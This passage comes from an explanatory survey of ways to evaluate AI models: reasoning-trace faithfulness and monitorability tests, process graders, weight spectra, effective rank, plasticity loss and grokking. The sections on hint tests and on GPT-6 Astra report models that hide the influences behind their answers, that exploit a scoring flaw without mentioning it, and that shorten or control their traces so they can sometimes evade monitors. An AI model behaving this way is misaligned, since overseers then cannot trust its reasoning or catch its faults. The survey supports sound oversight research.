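| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base its answer on them. An expert can correct a wrong concept and see the answer change. Attention maps show which words a model gives the most weight at each step, but researchers often use them only to illustrate a behaviour, without stating a claim that could be proved wrong. The table contains broad judgements, not measurements, and omits activation patching and attribution graphs.

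By these standards, the Dallas experiment is fairly strong. The graph implied that activating "California" would produce "Sacramento", and the model could have output something else. The experiment is weaker on reproducibility, because another transcoder might divide the model into different features. The three rules for the SQL models are falsifiable, because an example can fall short of each rule's threshold. But Habibi and colleagues compared only one model of each kind, so another training run might give different pass rates. They also did not test whether passing the rules on one set of tables predicts correct queries on another.

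*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model mechanisms, proposes a five-dimension framework for judging such claims. It also lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation among the risks of relying on this research for safety. For example, an evaluator who found only the two-step path from Dallas to Austin might wrongly conclude that the model never uses the shortcut.

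Prediction is the most useful standard for an evaluator because it connects the mechanism to errors that users would see. If the SQL model trained without schemas relies on memorised names, it should fail on tables with unusual names, even when the schema is in the prompt. Anyone can test this without access to the activations. Knowing the mechanism helps most when it leads evaluators to a test that nobody would otherwise have thought to run.

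## Does written reasoning reveal where a model went wrong?

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so anyone who can see this trace can look for the mistake in it without access to the activations. Whether this reveals where the model went wrong depends on two separate properties of the trace. A trace is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer.

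A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then uses 54 in its answer has produced an invalid but faithful trace, which makes the error easy to find. The Claude model added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. That description is valid arithmetic but unfaithful, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model adds.

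### Grading single steps

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a well-known one in 2023, using human labels for the steps of maths solutions. If the model gives step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct, the score of a solution with $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.98 gives an overall score of 0.82. If one step's score drops to 0.3, the overall score drops to 0.25, and a reader can see from the low step score which step to check.

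Human labels are expensive, so some researchers restart the model from each step and use the success rate of these rollouts instead. Subhnil and colleagues point out that this measures something different from validity. Suppose a model makes a sign error in step 3 and corrects it in step 5. Step 3 is invalid, but most continuations from it succeed. In step 9, the model makes a valid substitution that leads to an integral it can't solve, so no continuation from there succeeds. A teacher would mark step 3, but someone who wants to rescue the run needs to find step 9. Hidden-state probes located steps like step 9 no better than a rule based on length.

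ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024, tests the graders. It contains 3,400 maths solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. A grader has to name that step or report that every step is correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a grader that approves everything scores 0.

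Some flawed solutions end in the right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same step incorrectly turns 26/63 into 2/3. A grader that has learned to associate right answers with sound steps will miss this kind of error.

Steps are harder to grade outside maths. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a jury of three OpenAI models to judge whether analyses of possible security flaws in code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, its majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect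 ones. When required to quote evidence from the code, it instead rated almost nothing as correct.

The task was hard for people too, but not hopeless. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Graders who agree on 70% of cases when chance would give 40% have a kappa of 0.5. Two human graders given the same inputs as the jury had a kappa of 0.56 with each other, and the jury had a kappa of about 0.15 with each of them.

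### Right answers from invalid traces

A program can check steps exactly if it has access to the problem's structure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a generator of school maths problems. One problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and facts about a manatee's organs, and asks how many organs a marsh contains. Each sentence of a reasoning trace computes one quantity from earlier ones, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The program checks that every name has a definition, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct and that the trace ends with the requested quantity.

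The researchers trained a small language model, with 124 million weights, on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. It answered practically all such problems correctly, almost always with a valid trace. On problems with 23 operations, its accuracy was 58.0%, and 31.6% of its right answers had invalid traces. It therefore produced both a right answer and a valid trace on only about 40% of these longer problems.

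More than half of the invalid traces behind right answers had no arithmetic or formatting error, but used the wrong quantity in a step. The answer can still be right if the wrong quantity happens to equal the correct one (both are 21, for example), or if the next step multiplies the wrong number by 0. A reader who only rechecked the arithmetic would approve these traces. The program can also miss errors, because it doesn't check whether a step should add or multiply.

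Puduppully and colleagues also trained some models on traces with a small fraction of the words shuffled, and others on traces from different problems.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

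The model trained on 10% shuffling never wrote a valid trace, but its accuracy matched that of the model trained on valid ones. One garbled sentence is enough to fail the check, and the rest of the trace may still carry useful intermediate results, which could explain the match. More surprisingly, the models in the last row wrote about quantities from other problems and still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so they must have computed those answers without writing the steps down. Their accuracy fell as the problems got longer, to 30% at eleven operations and about 20% at fifteen. For comparison, a program that always answers 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

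These are tiny models trained on a single task, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot. An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, as Puduppully and colleagues note. But the traces became less reliable as the problems differed more from the training data, even though that data was clean and the models had no incentive to hide anything.

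### Final answers and full proofs

Many maths competitions require only a number, which a program can grade, but olympiads require a proof, in which a flawed step loses marks even if the conclusion is true. In the 2025 study *Proof or Bluff?*, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and every other model less than 5%, although several of them did well in competitions that require only a final answer.

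That result was soon out of date. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, for their proofs on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. The low scores in *Proof or Bluff?* are therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can prove, but they still illustrate how much a final-answer score can leave out.

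An expert grading a model's proof can confirm that each line follows from the one before, but this doesn't show whether the model found the proof that way.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

One way to test faithfulness is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tasks. In the truncation test, they cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If $m(t)$ is the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only the fraction $t$ of its trace, the area over the curve is

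$$\text{AOC}=1-\int_0^1 m(t)\,dt$$

An AOC of 0 means the answer never depended on the trace. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. With 24% changed to 20%, the original model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%.

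| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The model's answers depended on its trace for algebra but mostly not for easy science questions, which it could answer without one. Relying on the trace did not always improve accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest reliance, as measured by AOC, but almost no gain in accuracy. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces than smaller ones, perhaps because they needed them less.

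Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a trace might help for reasons unrelated to its content. Replacing the trace with a row of dots gave the model extra computation but did not improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the trace left performance about the same, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information.

A finer version of the truncation test uses probabilities. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a trace $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, *LIFT* (2025) gives the importance of step $i$ and everything after it as

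$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

If cutting the trace before step $i$ lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, its log-probability falls by 0.41 nats, even though it is still the most likely answer.

Neither test settles whether a trace is faithful. A model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, which counts as evidence of unfaithfulness. A model can also settle on an answer early and then describe its reasons accurately. If the answer changes, the trace influenced it, but the words need not mean what they appear to mean, as the shuffled traces illustrate. The tests are better for comparing methods. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the text changed answers much more often when models split a question into subquestions than when they wrote an ordinary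 trace.

### Planting a hint

The other common test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and keeps the cases where the model switches to B. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the trace mentions the hint. If 30 out of 100 answers switch to B and 12 of those traces mention the professor, the rate is 40%.

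Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that features such as a suggested answer systematically influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them. Those models did not write the long reasoning traces that later models learned to produce. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) compared reasoning models with models that lack these traces and found that the reasoning models acknowledged hints more often than the others, which rarely did.

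Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found that their written reasoning still usually didn't acknowledge the hints that changed their answers. The rate of acknowledgement was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate a little, but it soon levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit a flaw in the scoring, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

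Traces that left out the hint were longer on average in Anthropic's study, so brevity alone did not explain the omissions. But when the January study compared two responses to the same question, the one that omitted the cue was shorter 69% to 82% of the time for the three reasoning models. Both results can hold if hard questions lead to long traces and frequent omissions, while leaving out the cue shortens the response to any given question. In that case, rewarding short traces would also reward omitting the cue.

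Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the kind of training predicted them better than model size did. Rates also varied by category of hint, and the least acknowledged category had a rate of 35.5%. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

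A keyword search also found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Models may instead leave it out because answers are short and nobody asked them to list their influences. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

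These rates are not comparable between studies because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models raised it to 82.6%, and a stricter judge, which required the trace to treat the hint as a real reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. For one Qwen model, the results differed by 30.6 percentage points. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. The difference between DeepSeek-R1's 39% in 2025 and the higher rates in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of progress.

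### Omissions and necessary steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text can't include everything that happens in a large network. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of traces failed the hint test in every setting. When they replaced the failed traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so some of those traces affected the answers even though they left out the hint.

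They also sampled more traces per question. If $c$ of $n$ traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ does is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this value reached nearly 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b at $k=16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was in the metadata or in a visual pattern, extra samples barely raised it.

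This measure can be much higher than the chance that any one trace mentions the hint. If a model mentions the hint in 16 of 128 traces, faithful@16 is 0.90, but a person who reads one trace has only a one in eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned. Extra samples can show that a model is able to report an influence, but someone monitoring a deployed model normally has only the trace it wrote.

A stronger defence of traces is that hint tests are too easy to require written reasoning. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. But if a task requires more dependent steps than the model can hold internally, it has to write some of them down. A trace could therefore reveal a long plan even if it omits small influences.

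This defence weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured this ability as a 50% time horizon, like METR's, on competition maths problems that models had to solve without any written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the rise is real, models no longer need to write out their reasoning for many tasks that used to require it.

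### Measuring monitorability

For someone who wants to catch bad behaviour, a trace doesn't have to be a complete record of the computation. It has to contain enough for a reader to notice the problem. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it sees. OpenAI measures it with three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the evaluators change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer.
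- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor identifies the steps that the model took.
- In an outcome test, the evaluators can check a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor predicts it.

The score, called g-mean², combines the monitor's recall, here called the true positive rate (TPR), with its true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. The squared geometric mean of two rates is their product:

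$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace can score well even if the trace adds no information. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. OpenAI therefore compares monitors that see only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. On average, monitors that saw the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs, so the traces added information in these tests.

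Checking the text directly can give an earlier warning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed for the answer). Neither rating requires an example of misbehaviour. However, a legible and complete argument can still be unfaithful.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

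When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. At most trace lengths, a monitor that saw only the reasoning trace did worse on Astra. The main reason was that Astra wrote shorter traces, some nearly empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of similar length.

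In other cases, Astra's traces still did not reveal what had influenced its answers, which is the failure that the hint tests measure. On a set of health questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers, however, cited such influences more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Monitors given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol overall, while monitors given everything generally did worse.

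The monitor in these comparisons was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret traces in its own style more easily. That could exaggerate Astra's decline, though it would not explain the empty traces.

Astra can also control what its trace looks like. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but found no sign that it can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI still considered the release justified because Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new evidence of good behaviour.

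The cause of the increase in control over traces is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra has a looped design, like the model Kirin studied, which allows more computation before any text appears. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the increase, which occurred during reinforcement learning, along with a rise in the ability to work without a trace. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the looped design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

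Even a faithful reasoning trace is useful only to people who can see it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's raw reasoning was compressed but mostly understandable. Outside developers who use the model through OpenAI's interface receive summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in the institute's long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

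## What can be seen in a network's weights and representations?

Someone who has a network's weights can measure the whole network instead of checking its answers one at a time. Such measurements could reveal faults that no test question triggers, such as a layer that training barely shaped or a lost ability to learn new things. Researchers have linked several of these measurements to failures in small networks, but they have much less evidence for large current models.

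### Weight spectra

A layer's weights form one or more matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N\ge M$, the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of

$$X=\frac{1}{N}W^TW$$

measure how strongly $W$ stretches its input along $M$ perpendicular directions. If $W$ contains only random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt{M/N})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{M/N})^2$. For a large square matrix, this is the range from 0 to 4. Training usually makes a few directions much stronger than the rest, which gives the histogram of eigenvalues a long tail.

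Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe this tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$ is

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 4. If $\alpha$ is 4, it divides the density by 16, so large eigenvalues are much rarer. When $n$ eigenvalues lie at or above a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$, the simplest estimate is

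$$\alpha=1+\frac{n}{\sum_i\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

For eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a cutoff of 1, this gives 1.96. In practice, a program chooses the cutoff that makes the power law fit best.

According to the theory behind this method, well-trained layers have an $\alpha$ between about 2 and 4, and lower is better. An $\alpha$ far above 6 suggests that the layer is poorly trained or has too many weights for the data, although the estimate itself is unreliable in that range. To compare whole models, Martin and colleagues average $\alpha$ over the $L$ weight matrices, weighting each one by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue:

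$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\log\lambda_{\max,l}$$

They computed this for public image classifiers and compared it with the published test accuracies. The table shows the share of variation in test error ($R^2$) that a straight line explains when fitted to either $\hat\alpha$ or the largest eigenvalues alone.

| Model series | Models | $\hat\alpha$ | Largest eigenvalues alone |
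|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These correlations are strong for a method that uses no test data, but the power law improved on the simpler measure in only two of the four series. Models within a series also differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones tend to be more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth would therefore predict accuracy well.

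The broader comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. It covers 108 of more than 400 models, because Martin and colleagues left out architectures with fewer than five models and those where the metric did not correlate positively with test error. A metric that was pure noise would correlate positively for about half of the architectures, and averaging over only that half would make it look predictive.

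Language models gave mixed results. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers as OpenAI's original GPT and learned from more and better text, but its $\hat\alpha$ was worse, at 9.62 against GPT's 7.01. The largest eigenvalues in some of GPT's layers were unusually small, which lowered its weighted average. Without the weighting, $\alpha$ ranked the two models correctly, reaching 12 in some layers of GPT but staying at or below 6 in GPT-2 small. However, the unweighted average barely differed between three larger versions of GPT-2, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 in order of size. An evaluator would therefore have to know in advance which average to use.

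Later tests support the method within limits. In 2023, Yaoqing Yang, working with Martin, Mahoney and others, compared 28 metrics on hundreds of transformers trained for the study and 51 public ones. Metrics based on the tail of the spectrum correlated with quality more strongly than better-known metrics did. But in 2021, Martin and Mahoney had tested models from a prediction contest and found that the power-law exponent ranked models of the same depth well but could do poorly when they pooled models of different depths.

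Yuanzhe Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a matrix's shape also affects the estimate. The formula for random matrices helps explain why. The eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4 for a square matrix, but between 0.25 and 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns, although neither matrix has learned anything. Hu and colleagues correct for this by measuring smaller blocks that all have the same proportions.

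Researchers have also used $\alpha$ on somewhat larger language models, for example to choose how many weights to remove from each layer of Llama models. This suggests that $\alpha$ carries information about individual layers. None of these studies tested whether it can predict which questions a model will get wrong.

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) tests how much the weights reveal without a theory of what to look for. It trains predictors on simple statistics of the weights, using a collection of 120,000 small image classifiers. The predictors ranked networks by accuracy with an $R^2$ above 0.98, and they could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to train the predictors. There are too few frontier models to train such a predictor on a collection of that size.

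### Effective rank

Representation collapse is a failure in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same hidden state, or hidden states that vary in only a few directions. Later layers then have little to work with. To measure it, an evaluator runs many inputs through the network, stacks the hidden states into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the hidden states extend in each direction. Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli defined the effective rank in 2007 as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

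$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Four equal singular values each have a share of 0.25, so the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it counts every nonzero singular value equally.

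In 2023, Quentin Garrido and colleagues used this measure, which they called RankMe, to compare image models trained without labels. Among models trained by the same method with different settings, those with a higher effective rank tended to do better on later classification tasks, so developers could use the measure to choose settings without labelled data.

A high effective rank doesn't show that a network's representations are useful, because a network that gave every input a random vector would also have one. A low effective rank isn't always a fault. A classifier can sort images into ten classes perfectly with hidden states that cluster around ten points, and a layer with 512 entries could then have an effective rank of 10 or less.

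Very large activations make effective rank harder to interpret in language models. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few activations can be as much as 100,000 times larger than the others. One direction with such large activations could produce the shares in the second example even if the other three directions contained everything that distinguishes one input from another. RankMe's success with image models therefore does not establish that a low effective rank predicts wrong answers from a large language model. Evaluators can check whether one direction is lowering the value by removing the largest direction and recomputing the effective rank.

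### Inactive units and loss of plasticity

A network can do well on its current task but be unable to learn the next one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but loses an old one.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of photograph. In one version of this experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The tasks were not getting harder, so the network had become worse at learning. They also found that, over long sequences of tasks, effective rank fell, weights grew and more units became inactive.

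An inactive unit outputs 0 for every input. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,x-5)$ and its inputs range from 0 to 3. Its output is always 0, and a small change to its weights leaves it at 0. Training adjusts weights according to how such changes affect the error, so it doesn't adjust this unit's weights, and the unit stays inactive unless its inputs change.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually replacing a small share of little-used units with new random ones. This supports the idea that unused units contribute to the problem, but replacing them also adds randomness, which may help in other ways. Clare Lyle and colleagues had found in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity without units getting stuck like this, so counting inactive units can miss the failure. They linked the loss of plasticity to how the error curves as the weights change.

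Dohare and colleagues tested image classifiers and simulated robots, not large language models. Many current language models use activation functions whose output is rarely exactly 0, so an evaluator has to decide how close to 0 counts as inactive. The result also depends on the inputs, because a unit that is inactive on English prose may be active on Korean or computer code. The direct test of a model's ability to learn is to train a copy of it on something new and compare its learning speed with that of an earlier version.

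### Grokking and progress measures

In most training runs, accuracy on new examples improves along with accuracy on the training data. In grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022, accuracy on new examples improves much later. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with division modulo 97, where $x/y=z$ means that $y\times z$ leaves the remainder $x$ when divided by 97. The paper's transformer answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on other problems stayed near 0% for tens of thousands more steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000 steps.

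Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a small transformer that learns modular addition. The finished network treats numbers as angles, much as a clock does when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$. It then combines two numbers with the identity

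$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. If $p$ is prime and $k$ is not a multiple of it, this is 1 only for the right answer. With $p=97$ and $k=1$, however, the neighbouring answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of $k$, called frequencies, which separates the right answer from the rest.

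Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. A quantity that tracks the gradual formation of an ability is called a progress measure. One of theirs keeps only the frequencies that the finished network uses and measures how well the network would do with these alone. Another removes those frequencies and measures how much worse the network does on its training problems. The measures divide training into three phases:

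1. The network memorises the training problems.
2. The general method forms alongside the memorised answers.
3. The network loses the memorised answers, and accuracy on new problems jumps.

Gradual change in a network can make its accuracy on new problems jump. As a simplified example, suppose the memorising part of the network adds 5 to the logit of some wrong answer on every new problem, while the general method adds to the right answer's logit an amount that grows slowly from 0. The network gets every new problem wrong until that amount passes 5, and then gets them all right.

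One explanation for the switch is that the general method produces the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks the weights, then favours that method over memorisation. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset. But Sheppard and colleagues cite networks that grokked without weight decay, so it can't be the whole explanation.

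A progress measure could show that a model with perfect training accuracy is still memorising, or that an ability is about to appear. But as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive the measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. An evaluator who wants a warning during training does not yet have that mechanism to study.

A drop in a general measure of simplicity, such as intrinsic dimension or effective rank, is not enough on its own to show that a network has failed. Sheppard and colleagues cite work in which the dimensionality of the hidden states fell sharply just before or around the onset of grokking. Simpler hidden states accompanied success there, whereas under RankMe a low effective rank is a bad sign. The two kinds of measure can differ, because points along a winding curve have an intrinsic dimension of one but can spread in many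 directions.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether making hidden states more regular speeds up grokking. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on the transformer's hidden states, and rewarded the transformer for hidden states that were easy to rebuild. With weight decay in both cases, the best version took about a twelfth as many steps to grok as training without the reward, based on medians over eight runs. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the regularity and generalisation came sooner. The step count leaves out the computation used to train the autoencoder.

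*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites examples of grokking in networks other than transformers, and Barez and colleagues cite examples on tasks other than arithmetic. It is less clear whether grokking matters in large models, partly because they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. In 2025, Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou studied checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They reported delayed generalisation at different times for different groups of data, and internal measures that tracked it. However, Habibi and colleagues note that researchers have not yet applied the lessons of grokking to the practical evaluation of language tasks.

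### Fractured representations

Two networks can also give the same outputs but differ in how easily further training can extend what they have learned. The absolute value function $|x|$ is a simple example. A network can compute it as

$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

If a single later weight multiplies this sum by $k$, changing that weight changes the slope for both positive and negative numbers. Another network could fit the same points with separate weights for positive and negative numbers. Training that network on positive numbers alone could then change the slope for positive numbers and either leave the slope for negative numbers unchanged or disturb it.

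Kumar and colleagues call the second style a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" means changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. The two skull networks from the first section illustrate the difference. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the researchers could draw any neuron's activation across all pixels as a picture.

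Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network but only in the final layer of the conventionally trained one. Some neurons in the bred network correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth, and changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples of weight changes to show both networks at their best and released the complete set so that others could check the choice.

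Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look tidy if they combined its neurons differently. They tried an alternative set of directions and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still produced meaningful variations, and the trained one did not.

Wiring is a more serious confound, because the bred network has few connections, while the trained one started with a denser version of the same layers. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wiring on the same images. When they kept the bred network's sparse wiring, drew new random weights and trained conventionally, some symmetric features appeared. They got clearer structure by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. When they removed the same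 number of weights by three standard methods, the resulting networks scored 0 on the paper's measure of structure. Adding or removing a few layers also lowered the score.

They change each non-zero weight slightly, ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows a skull, and use the share of weights for which it does as the score. Unlike hand-picked examples, this score makes the comparison repeatable. But a weight whose change has no visible effect raises the score as much as one whose change opens the mouth, so the score measures robustness more directly than meaningful structure.

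The best evidence that the difference matters comes from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back, for example by opening and closing the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. After 30 cycles, the bred networks had forgotten less than conventionally trained ones on all four tasks of this kind. Every network forgot a lot on a fifth task, which was to add an arbitrary X to one side of the skull.

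The first four tasks favour the bred networks, because the target pictures came from changing single weights in those same networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image editor make two new targets, a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The bred network still resisted forgetting, though not every target they tried worked equally well. Wiring alone doesn't explain the advantage either, because conventionally trained networks with the same wiring as the bred ones forgot even more than the larger conventionally trained networks in the main comparison.

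In another control, the researchers trained new networks conventionally but also rewarded them for matching the bred network's internal distances between inputs. These networks forgot less than ordinary ones but more than the bred networks. They had changed the representation but not the later training, so the result supports the claim that structure affects forgetting.

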